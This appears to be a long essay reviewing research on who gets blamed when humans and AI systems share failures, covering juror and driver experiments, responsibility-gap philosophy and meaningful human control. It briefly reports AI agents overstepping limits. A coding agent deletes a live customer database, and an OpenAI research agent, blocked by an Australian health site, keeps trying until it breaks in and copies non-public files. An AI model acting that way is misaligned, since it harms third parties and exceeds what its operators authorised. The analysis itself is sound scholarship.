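Across their studies, however, the difference in blame between person and machine shrank as the conditions became more realistic. It was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first two studies and 10.7 in a fourth, in which 375 people read what looked like newspaper articles. A fifth study repeated this with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the difference fell to 2.6 points. Awad and Levine count this as a replication, since the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003) and 33 of the 40 demographic groups blamed the person more. But 2.6 points is a very small bias, and the estimate comes from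 their best sample.

### Does less control mean less blame?

An operator who could hardly have prevented the harm should presumably get less blame. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people reason this way. They recruited 250 licensed drivers and kept the 238 who passed attention checks. Everyone read about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and alerted the driver to take over immediately. The driver did not, and the car crashed.

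The story had five versions. In one, the driver was paying full attention. In the other four, the driver had been distracted for a short or a long period, either because they chose to use the car's entertainment system or because their mind wandered. Participants rated how aware and how able the driver was, and then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

Observers rated distracted drivers as much less aware of the situation than attentive ones, by about 31 points out of 100, and less able to take control. Yet they held distracted drivers more responsible, by about 10 points in the regression model. In the same model, the car got about 65 points less responsibility than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. It made no significant difference whether drivers had chosen to read the news or had drifted into thoughts about a holiday.

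Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because they think responsibility should fall as ability falls. That isn't obvious when drivers have reduced their own ability. Someone who reads the news at the wheel has a poor excuse for reacting late, much like the Uber safety driver with her phone. A driver whose mind wanders has a better excuse, since long spells of monitoring tend to cause mind-wandering, but participants made no allowance for this. Participants were also only slightly more lenient toward the driver who had watched the road throughout but still crashed, though they may have assumed that an attentive driver could have avoided the accident.

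Participants' comments help explain the result. Many said the driver was supposed to supervise the car or had accepted that duty by using it. Only a few mentioned human limits such as slow reactions, and those who did assigned the driver less responsibility. Most participants also had little experience of the task they were judging, as 201 of the 250 never or rarely drove a partially automated car.

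To give people the missing knowledge, Avery told the bail story to 80 more participants and had half of them also read about research showing that handovers put the person who takes over at a disadvantage. Their average was 49.4, almost exactly equal fault, compared with 38.3 for the others. The text stated plainly that handovers set people up to fail, so some participants may have just given the answer it suggested. The answers were also more spread out, and Avery suggests that a minority may have blamed the judge more after reading it. Still, the result suggests that explaining the operator's difficulties in an incident report could change how readers judge the operator.

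Beckers and colleagues cite several experiments in which the car had no steering wheel, pedals or other way to override it, and participants shifted responsibility to the car or its manufacturer. Observers therefore seem to care much more about whether a person had a control than about whether they could realistically have used it in time. A coding agent that asks for permission before running a command gives its user a control each time, even if the user has no practical way to tell what the command will do.

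### Professionals who disagree with an AI

A radiologist who reads a scan with AI help has more time than a driver and more expertise than most people who supervise machines. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how potential jurors judge such a radiologist after a mistake, using two stories and more than 1,300 participants (Medicine@Brown, 2025). In one story, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the delay in treatment led to the patient's death. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, the legal standard for how carefully a doctor must act.

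The share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025):

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
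| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who missed a problem fared considerably worse if an AI had spotted it, but was not significantly protected if the AI had missed it too. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that Bernstein calls this a possible "AI penalty".

Some penalty is reasonable, because a radiologist who has seen a warning knows more than one who has not and has less excuse for missing the bleed. But if most of the AI's warnings are false alarms, even a careful radiologist will often overrule it and will occasionally be wrong. Jurors who hear about only one scan, and know that the AI was right about it, can easily fall into the hindsight bias that Fischhoff described. Telling them the AI's error rates can correct for this. Error rates also helped the radiologist when the AI had missed the problem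 too, probably because a scan that a generally reliable AI gets wrong looks hard.

Jurors also care about how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who found no bleed although the AI had flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of jurors who read the first version thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read the second. The radiologist reached the same conclusion in both versions, so a second look can reduce blame without preventing the error.

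One of the researchers warned that radiologists have an incentive to go along with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high" (Penn State Health News, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026). If so, blame from juries would encourage automation bias, which makes human oversight less useful. Radiologists who always deferred to the AI would avoid blame for overruling it, but they would also stop catching its mistakes.

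### Wording

Company statements differ in whether they name a person as the one who did something. In 2010 the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky published three experiments on how such wording affects blame and punishment. Participants read about an accident in either agentive language, which names who did it ("ripped the costume"), or non-agentive language, which describes only what happened ("the costume ripped"). Those who read the agentive version blamed the person more and wanted them to pay more for the damage. The wording had this effect even when the incident was well known and participants watched it on video, as with Justin Timberlake exposing Janet Jackson's breast in the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show. For that incident, the agentive wording raised the proposed fines by about half.

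In a statement quoted by Awad and Levine, Tesla said of a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016 that "neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed" a white trailer against a bright sky, "so the brake was not applied". Tesla named the car's software and the driver equally in the first half of the sentence and nobody in the second. The press still concentrated on the driver and spread a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, for which investigators found no evidence.

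Fausey and Boroditsky studied accidents involving people, not AI, so their results do not show what happens when a company writes "user error" instead of "the agent deleted the database". The car experiments do not settle this either. Awad and Levine varied whether participants rated the car or its manufacturer, but did not analyse the difference. Avery varied the question. He had 35 people judge one crash each and asked them who was at fault, who caused it, who deserved the blame and who should be legally liable. The answers were practically the same. With so few participants he could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that ordinary readers do not distinguish these claims as Porter and colleagues do. If a company writes "user error" and means only that an employee was one of the causes, people will probably read it as blame.

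### When people blame the machine

When only the machine makes a mistake, observers do blame it, and almost as much as they blame a human who is the only one at fault. Awad and Levine also told participants about a car in which a person was driving correctly until the machine monitoring them swerved and killed a pedestrian. The earlier version of the paper gives the machine's average rating as 84 and the driver's as 19. When the roles were reversed and the person swerved, the person's rating was 87 and the machine's was 16.

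This limits what one can infer from the studies of shared mistakes. Observers are lenient toward machines and their makers when a person has also made a mistake, but not in general. A company therefore has a reason to look for an employee's mistake even after it has found a fault in its AI. Awad and Levine worry that juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers for the same reason, and they suggest that national safety rules may be necessary.

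People who supervise machines may see their own part differently from how outsiders see it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos of ten drone flights, each with an emergency, and choose an action within seven seconds. The screen always listed six actions, but for some groups a support system had greyed out all but four, two or one of them. In the last flight every action led to a crash, so that everyone had a failure to judge.

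Participants with one available action felt less morally responsible than the others, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one option could also reject it and do nothing, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. This supports Sterz and colleagues' point that an option has to be able to help to count as a real one.

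It is less clear whether these participants shifted the blame to the AI. Faas and colleagues say in their summary that judgements about the AI and its developer did not change with the number of options. But their results show a significant difference in the AI's rating between people with one option and people with six, and no change in the developer's rating. At most, then, participants blamed the AI, but not its developer, for what they no longer felt responsible for.

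Some people may deliberately use a machine to deflect blame. Awad and Levine mention a suspicion that judges rely on risk scores so that they will be blamed less if someone they release commits a crime. In one such case, public discussion focused on the algorithm. Avery's bail experiment suggests that this works only in part, because his participants still assigned more fault to the judge than to the AI, though by a smaller margin than in the car crashes.

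### How much blame is too much?

Judging whether blame is excessive requires knowing how much the person deserves, and a rating of 73 out of 100 does not measure that. The researchers use various comparisons instead. Awad and Levine hold that two drivers who make the same mistake should get the same blame. By that standard, the gap in blame between person and machine is unjustified, but observers could be blaming the person too much or the machine too little. One could also argue that a machine deserves no moral blame, and that the fair comparison is with its manufacturer.

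Another way to judge whether observers blame the human too much is to compare people paired with an AI to people paired with another person. Observers gave the judge in Avery's study a larger share of the fault when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a person, which looks like too much blame. In Awad and Levine's first study, observers blamed the human monitor no more when the monitor was paired with a machine than with a person, so that result doesn't look like excessive blame.

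Beckers and colleagues come closest to a standard of deserved blame, since they say explicitly that responsibility should be no greater than ability. They compare participants' ratings of the two and treat any responsibility rating higher than the ability rating as unreasonable. But the two scales measure different things, so 40 points of responsibility can't be equated with 40 points of ability. Beckers and colleagues also asked only how "responsible" each party was, and deliberately left participants free to think of causal, legal, moral or role responsibility. A driver whose role is to supervise a car can be fully responsible in that sense without having had a fair chance to prevent the crash.

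The clearest test would be how much observers blame someone with no control at all. In Awad and Levine's second study, the person inside a fully automated car had no part in the driving but still got an average of about 30 points, which looks like undeserved blame. However, the maker of an ordinary car that a person drove into a pedestrian got 18 or 36 points, depending on the story, although the car was not at fault. Some participants may avoid the bottom of the scale, or believe that everybody involved in a death bears some responsibility.

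The experiments are therefore better evidence that people treat humans and machines unevenly than that they blame humans too much. When a human and a machine both contribute to a failure, people tend to blame the machine and its maker less than they would if no human had been involved. Whether an individual operator got too much blame depends on how much effective control they had, which only evidence about the incident can show.

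### From questionnaires to verdicts

Participants in these studies knew the stories were invented, and their answers had no consequences. Awad and Levine argue that this matters less here than in other moral psychology, because hypothetical answers are mainly unreliable when people predict their own behaviour, and these participants were judging somebody else's. They concede that emotional details, commentary and community leaders also shape real opinions.

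A trial differs even more from these experiments, because jurors hear from both sides, see far more evidence than a vignette gives, and get instructions on the law. Telling participants about an AI's error rate or the problems of handovers changed their answers considerably, and a competent defence lawyer would bring up both. Jurors also deliberate, which none of Avery's participants did. He notes that research on deliberation is inconsistent, but that groups sometimes end up with more extreme views than their members began with, so discussion could make the bias worse.

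The Uber and Air France cases cannot settle whether observers blame the human too much, because neither ended in a jury verdict. But expectations about juries can affect the outcome even without a trial. Avery points out that insurers and defence lawyers would change their settlement offers if they thought the average juror would blame the driver.

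## When is a person morally responsible for what an automated system does?

Surveys of whom people blame don't establish who deserves blame. Philosophers have traditionally required two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. Matthias (2004) writes in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose it over suitable alternatives.

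Together, the two conditions require much the same things as effective control. The engineer at the online retailer had some control because she could refuse the command, but she lacked knowledge if the approval screen showed only the name of a script.

Devitt (2022), who writes about military AI, holds that poorly informed people are blameworthy only if they kept themselves uninformed through their own actions. If the engineer had switched off a preview of each script's contents, her ignorance would be her own doing. This is harder to say of someone who didn't open one script out of sixty when the others had done no harm.

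### The argument for a responsibility gap

If the engineer lacked control or knowledge, perhaps everyone else did too. A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for it. Matthias thought learning machines would make such gaps common.

With an ordinary machine, he wrote, the operating manual settles the matter. It tells operators what the machine will do, which gives them control over it. People who burn down their house while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that. Matthias's argument that this arrangement breaks down for learning machines has five steps:

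1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for a machine's actions if they could not sufficiently control them.
2. Designers of learning machines lose that control. Nobody can read off what a neural network has learned, and a machine that keeps learning in use will pick up behaviour from people and situations its designers never saw.
3. Such machines have to make mistakes, because they learn by trial and error. A mistake therefore doesn't prove that the designer was careless.
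4. Operators often can't supervise the machine, because it has more information than they do or acts too fast.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

He concluded that nobody can justly be held responsible for a growing class of harms. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. In another, a robot dog that teaches itself to gallop to save its battery runs into a child.

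The point about supervision fits coding agents well, as the engineer's sixty commands illustrate. The point about learning fits less well, because developers usually finish training a model before they release it, so the agent would not have been retraining itself in the retailer's office. But its commands depend on the files and instructions it reads there, so its developer still could not predict each one. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adds that responsibility gaps can arise without learning machines, as they do in large bureaucracies.

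A more serious weakness is that Matthias demands predictions about the particular case. He dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will. Yet people often deserve blame for risks they knew only statistically, as drunk drivers do even though they can't predict whom they will hit. Similarly, the retailer's managers needed to know only that an agent with such broad access might eventually try something destructive, not which command would delete the database. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its product without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point, when it may be the main one in many real incidents.

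### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The AI has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime. Sparrow considers whom they could charge when an AI does it.

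The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets. An autonomous system by its nature can also make choices that its programmers didn't predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon into battle, just as officers do when they order long-range artillery to fire. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for existing weapons. But an artillery shell doesn't choose its target, and the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less its orders determine what happens. At some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the weapon's choice.

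The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone morally responsible makes sense only if we can punish them, and that punishment has to make them suffer. A machine that could suffer in a morally serious way would be a person in its own right, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines to spare soldiers' lives.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to bear full responsibility. He believes a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

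He also considers the obvious remedy of having a person approve every attack. He expects this to work only for a while, because battles are getting faster and enemies can cut the link between the weapon and its supervisor. A pilot who makes the final decision may also depend on a computer to identify the targets. The engineer had the same problem if all she knew about the command came from the agent.

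His argument only partly applies to today's AI agents. Unlike shells, agents choose their own methods, but a company that gives an agent access to live systems knows it is taking a risk. The Hugging Face breach is closer to Sparrow's example, because OpenAI's models attacked an organisation that nobody had told them to attack. But OpenAI had still decided to run capable models with safeguards off. Sparrow doesn't say exactly how autonomous a system must be before a decision like that stops making the deployer responsible.

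### Four replies

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. He argues that people can be responsible for such harm because they are in command. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses drunk driving, a familiar example of the same general idea. The driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, but chose to drink earlier, knowing they would drive afterwards. In the retailer's case, responsibility might go back to whoever gave the agent access to live data.

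This reply applies the two conditions to an earlier time, but someone must still have met them then. If the managers had tested the agent thoroughly and had good reason to think it safe, there may be no blameworthy earlier choice. It is also unclear how much blame a careless choice deserves when the same choice does no harm at most companies.

A different reply spreads responsibility across an organisation. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to do this for autonomous weapons. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who criticises armies for blaming civilian deaths on a few bad soldiers when the rules of engagement and standard procedures made those deaths likely. Crawford wants to hold both individuals and military organisations morally responsible. Critics object that an organisation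 cannot feel guilt, although people seem to blame companies for their actions.

Sharing responsibility avoids the mistake of looking for a single culprit, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame. The administrator, the manager and the designer of the approval screen may each have made a small and fairly reasonable decision. Political theorists call this difficulty the problem of many hands. Blaming the retailer as a whole may be right, but it doesn't show what any of these people should have done differently.

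Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible practice, which people can extend to new technology. He may be right, but people can still hold the wrong person responsible. Participants in Avery's crash experiments readily held someone responsible, nearly always the driver. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle, but that would not show who is responsible when one of them kills the wrong people.

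In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges people who worry about responsibility gaps to specify when they occur and why they would be bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that gaps are bad because people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful. Victims are also less likely to get compensation and may look for a scapegoat.

Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare responsibility gaps to the collapse of a well-built bridge. If the engineers took every reasonable precaution, nobody is to blame, and society can accept that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that nobody has yet settled what counts as a reasonable precaution for AI. They don't want to leave that decision to technical experts. They point out that courts have moved away from letting doctors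 alone define medical negligence, because professional opinion can be biased or serve the profession's own interests.

John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) concerns decisions in which every option violates an important moral claim. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. The doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, even after choosing well. Danaher suggests that delegating some such choices to a machine can spare people this burden, but only if they accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result.

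The argument is plausible for the ventilator, but deleting a customer database was a mistake that a login with fewer permissions would have prevented, not a tragic choice. Someone also has to decide which choices are tragic enough to delegate, and that person is responsible for the decision. A company could exploit the argument by describing a preventable failure as an unavoidable trade-off.

### Meaningful human control

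The replies concern where investigators should look for responsibility after an accident. Meaningful human control is meant to ensure beforehand that someone will be responsible. It means enough control that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understands it.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 used it to demand that humans remain in control of, and morally responsible for, decisions to use lethal force. It became popular partly because it means more than having a human present. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but doesn't control it in any useful sense. Many governments and scholars endorsed the principle before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required.

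Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for everyday actions. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic person who can't step outside to help someone recognises a good reason but can't act on it. Someone who acts because of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process by which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for controlling it: tracking and tracing.

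Tracking requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, not just to produce good results. One example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Checking for tracking requires asking what the system would have done if the relevant facts had been different.

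At the retailer, the relevant fact was whether the database was live or a test copy. If the agent would have issued the same command either way, it was not tracking the reason that mattered. But the tracking condition applies to the whole arrangement of people, software and rules, so the engineer could have made up for the agent's failure. She couldn't have done so if the screen looked identical in both cases, because she would then have approved the command either way.

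The managers could have done more by providing a login that reached only the test copy. Then neither the agent nor the engineer would have needed to notice the difference. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about automated cars. If a car can't interact safely with cyclists, a city can keep it under meaningful human control by giving it a separate lane.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an army could fail to meet this condition. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that using it properly is the commanders' job. The commanders accept that it is their job but overestimate the weapon. No one meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility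 gap.

The retailer may have had the same problem. The engineer knew that her colleagues would hold her accountable for what she approved, but she didn't know what the script would do. The managers may have known how far her login reached and that agents sometimes take drastic steps, but thought checking commands was her job. If so, nobody met the tracing condition for the deletion. But the gap came from how the retailer divided the work, so the managers may still deserve blame for creating it.

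A person can meet both conditions and still act badly. To win a battle, a commander might knowingly use a weapon that can't obey the laws of war. This meets both conditions, because the system responds to the commander's bad reasons and the commander is clearly culpable. Similarly, if the retailer's managers had knowingly accepted the risk to the database to get faster repairs, they would have had meaningful control, and it would have been hard to defend their decision.

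### Four kinds of gap

So far "responsible" has mostly meant "deserving blame". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this is only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing when an organisation uses AI.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody at the retailer or the AI company could have foreseen or prevented the deletion |
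| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | The engineer can't tell her colleagues why the agent chose to delete the database |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A benefits office can't explain a refusal because a contractor's software made the assessment |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | Managers see the agent only as a way to save time |

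An organisation can close one gap and leave others open. If the retailer dismisses the engineer, it has someone to blame, but it still can't explain the agent's choice, and its managers may go on treating safety as somebody else's job. Active responsibility, unlike the others, concerns what people do before any harm occurs.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that better explanations of AI decisions would be enough. Experts may be able to reconstruct an agent's reasoning weeks after an accident even if nobody could have predicted it. Explanations are also not always necessary for blame. A manager at a car company who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads is culpable even if nobody can explain why it crashed.

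They see meaningful human control as a way to address all four gaps together. Tracking makes investigators consider everyone whose reasons shape the system, including companies and regulators. They argue that the legal process after the fatal Uber crash relied on too narrow an idea of control and concentrated on the operator in the car. Tracing should prevent both scapegoating and impunity, because it connects responsibility to what people could understand and do.

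### Is the concept too vague?

Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined and said it gives designers no concrete guidance. The 2018 definitions do leave a lot open, since tracking requires a system to respond to the "relevant" reasons of the "relevant" people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that relevance depends on the context and that people may disagree about it. For example, a traffic authority may want an automated car to obey every speed limit, while the car's owner wants to arrive on time.

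Tracing is ambiguous too. The formal definition is satisfied if a person is "in the position to understand" that others may hold them responsible. Later in the paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control may be missing if commanders do not actually feel responsible. The retailer's managers could easily have worked out that the permissions were their responsibility, so they might satisfy the formal definition without feeling responsible, as the later version requires.

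Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to make the idea usable for engineers. They propose four properties that a system should have:

- Its designers define the morally significant situations in which it may operate, and it stays within them. The retailer could have ruled that no agent may change live customer data.
- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other. The agent should not treat a database as disposable while the engineer assumes it is safe.
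- A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. The retailer should either let the engineer restrict the agent's access or hold her less responsible for it.
- There are explicit links between what the AI does and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A record of who granted each permission, and who agreed to answer for it, would be one.

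These are much easier to apply than the original conditions, but they don't specify how much ability or authority is enough. Measuring the human share of a decision might help, but Douer and Meyer's formula for it gives the highest score to a reviewer who tosses a coin, even though that reviewer completely fails the tracking condition.

Devitt suggests adding questions about responsibility to an established interview method for reconstructing how people make difficult decisions. The answers could show whether operators feel detached from a decision or responsible for things they couldn't control. These feelings are relevant to tracing but can be mistaken, so an interviewer would also have to check them against what the operator could see and do.

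More recently, researchers have tried to measure the operator's condition as it changes. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) examines teams in which people supervise drone swarms after disasters. He wrote it for STEADFAST, a Dutch research project whose work includes systems that adjust the drones' autonomy to the operator's mental state, possibly using EEG recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Longo argues that researchers should judge these systems by whether they preserve the operator's capacity for moral judgement, as well as by performance.

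That is the right standard, but it is much harder to measure than workload. An EEG might show that an operator is overloaded, but not whether she understands why the drones ranked one group of survivors above another. The adjustment could even reduce her control if the system takes over decisions whenever she struggles with them.

Nobody has turned these measures into an agreed threshold for meaningful control. This makes the concept a poor basis for deciding close cases, such as whether an operator with forty seconds and a partial warning had enough control. But like the legal standard of reasonable care, it still works in clear cases. An engineer lacks meaningful control by any plausible threshold when the login has unrestricted access and the approval screen gives no information.

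### Control on paper

Another objection is that a company could satisfy tracing by appointing someone to take the blame. Suppose the retailer names the engineer as the "owner" of its coding agent, sends her on a course about the agent's weaknesses, and has her sign a form accepting responsibility for what the agent does. She now understands the system and knows others will hold her responsible, so the retailer appears to have met the condition as worded in 2018, even though she still can't change the login or require a second reviewer.

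In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) defend a similar arrangement. They propose that a person could accept responsibility for an autonomous machine's future actions in exchange for the prestige of an office, even if only the agreement connects that person to those actions. This would ensure that someone answers for the harm. An office-holder with real power would also have a strong reason to insist on a safer machine.

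But agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it. If someone agrees to pay a neighbour's parking fines, they owe the money, but they did not park the car. The engineer's agreement is an even weaker reason to blame her, because she gets no prestige from it and may lose her job if she refuses.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven anticipated this misuse. They wrote that tracing is "much more than" a way to find someone to blame, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. Their formal definition omits that ability, but later versions include it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci require the person to be capable of fulfilling their role, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require ability and authority in proportion to responsibility. The engineer with the signed form fails both stricter tests.

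However, her file would contain the same course certificate and signature if she did have control. Longo warns that audit trails and formal authorisations may "demonstrate control on paper" while operators remain formally responsible but lose any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. If a company then points to the signature to hide its own decisions, it comes close to what philosophers call agency laundering. Better evidence would be what happened when the engineer tried to use her supposed authority. If she asked for a login with fewer permissions a month before the deletion and got one, she had some control over the agent. If her managers ignored the request, her signature shows only that they had chosen whom to blame.

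## Does naming a human error preserve accountability or hide it?

A retailer that makes its engineer the "owner" of a coding agent is following common advice. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that management guidance now recommends making a named human accountable for an AI agent before the agent makes important decisions. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether governance that treats agents as "autonomous decision makers" will fail, and 72% agreed. One panellist, the chief executive Amit Shah, said the phrase enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary". SmarterArticles pointed out that naming one employee can also launder blame if that employee did not design the system and had little power to stop it.

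Both sides say they are defending accountability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens to ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. A company that attributes a failure to "human error" says only vaguely who is accountable, and doesn't say to whom or under which circumstances.

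### Reasons to name a human

The simplest argument for holding a human accountable is that accountability requires someone who can explain their conduct and bear the consequences, and an AI agent can't do either. Trent notes in *Don't Blame the Bot* (2026) that nobody can fire an agent or put it in front of a regulator, and that it can't absorb the cost of its mistakes. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made a related point in 1996 and restates it in the paper she co-wrote with Cooper and colleagues. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the death, but it has no intentions, so it can't be to blame.

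This argument rules out the machine, but it doesn't establish which human should answer for the failure, or that any human deserves blame, so there may be a responsibility gap. A company can also explain itself and pay a fine, so the retailer could satisfy the argument by answering as an organisation, without naming the engineer.

Another argument for naming a person is that victims and the courts need someone to question, and a name gives them somewhere to start. If everyone can say that "the system" decided, nobody has to answer. The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a rule or procedure makes the decision, so that the people it harms can't reach anyone with the power to change it. Today in the Markets cites as an example Britain's much-delayed scheme to compensate the Windrush generation, Commonwealth migrants whom the government had wrongly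 treated as illegal immigrants.

But an accountability sink usually has people working in it. A claimant may be able to phone the scheme and learn who picked up, but that is of little use if the person can't change the procedure. The retailer's engineer would be in the same position if a customer asked her why the agent could reach live data. SmarterArticles describes an interview study of 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend decisions that came from AI systems. Removing the human decision-maker can also be useful. Today in the Markets describes a hiring process that lets a chief executive turn down a friend's incompetent nephew without causing offence. Fixed rules can be unfair, but outsiders can detect and measure their unfairness more easily than that of snap judgements.

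Supporters of naming a human also argue that doing so in advance should prevent some harm, because people are more careful when they expect to answer for the result. Cooper and colleagues reason this way about strict liability, a legal rule that makes someone compensate victims even without proof of fault. They expect it to motivate "extraordinary care", but they don't cite a study that measured this.

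But they would impose strict liability on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, and a company that names an operator often ignores that condition. The engineer might read her sixty scripts more carefully, but she still couldn't restrict her own login. Fear of blame can also make people careful in the wrong way. For example, it might lead radiologists to defer to an AI.

The last argument for naming a human is that "the AI did it" is itself an excuse. Nissenbaum called this the computer as scapegoat. Once people have one explanation for an injury, she wrote, "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated". The habit is old. In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that 83% attributed decision-making or intentions to computers.

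The Irish Times column *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (October 2026) applies Nissenbaum's bullet comparison to a case from June 2026, in which OpenAI asked an internal research agent to collect public information about spending on medicine. When an Australian government health statistics site blocked its requests, the agent tried one approach after another until it got in, and it copied public and non-public files to an OpenAI server. OpenAI's spokesman said its "models took actions we did not intend". The columnist replied that OpenAI's staff had chosen the assignment and designed the guardrails.

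The column's best evidence is OpenAI's delay in disclosing the break-in. The agent broke in on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered this on 11 August but told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a generic mailbox. That 30-day delay was entirely a human decision, and it is missing from a story about a misbehaving agent.

But a company can use an employee as a scapegoat just as easily. Cooper and colleagues call this "the human user as scapegoat" and cite accidents with Tesla's Autopilot. A manufacturer can draw attention away from a confusing interface or misleading instructions by saying the user misused the system. Nissenbaum's objection therefore applies to any convenient explanation that ends the inquiry early. The Irish Times columnist avoids this problem by asking who sent the agent, why they didn't restrain it and why they didn't intervene sooner.

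### Reasons to distrust the label

Critics of the "human error" label worry that investigators will stop at the person closest to the failure. If the operator's act seems to explain what happened, investigators have little reason to look at earlier decisions, and the people who made those decisions never have to answer for them. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called the underlying difficulty "the problem of many hands". NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* explains that some harm comes from group decisions or from circumstances that build up over time. Searching for one culprit can then hide serious problems and make a scapegoat of whoever is blamed.

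Nissenbaum found many hands at several levels in software. Nobody at a software company makes all the decisions about a product. Separate teams write its parts, often using outside code, and the finished program depends on other programs and on hardware that may be faulty. Cooper and colleagues add that AI developers now reuse whole models that other companies trained for general purposes. The retailer's agent might combine one company's model with another's software tools, and the command to delete the database might result from how the two interact.

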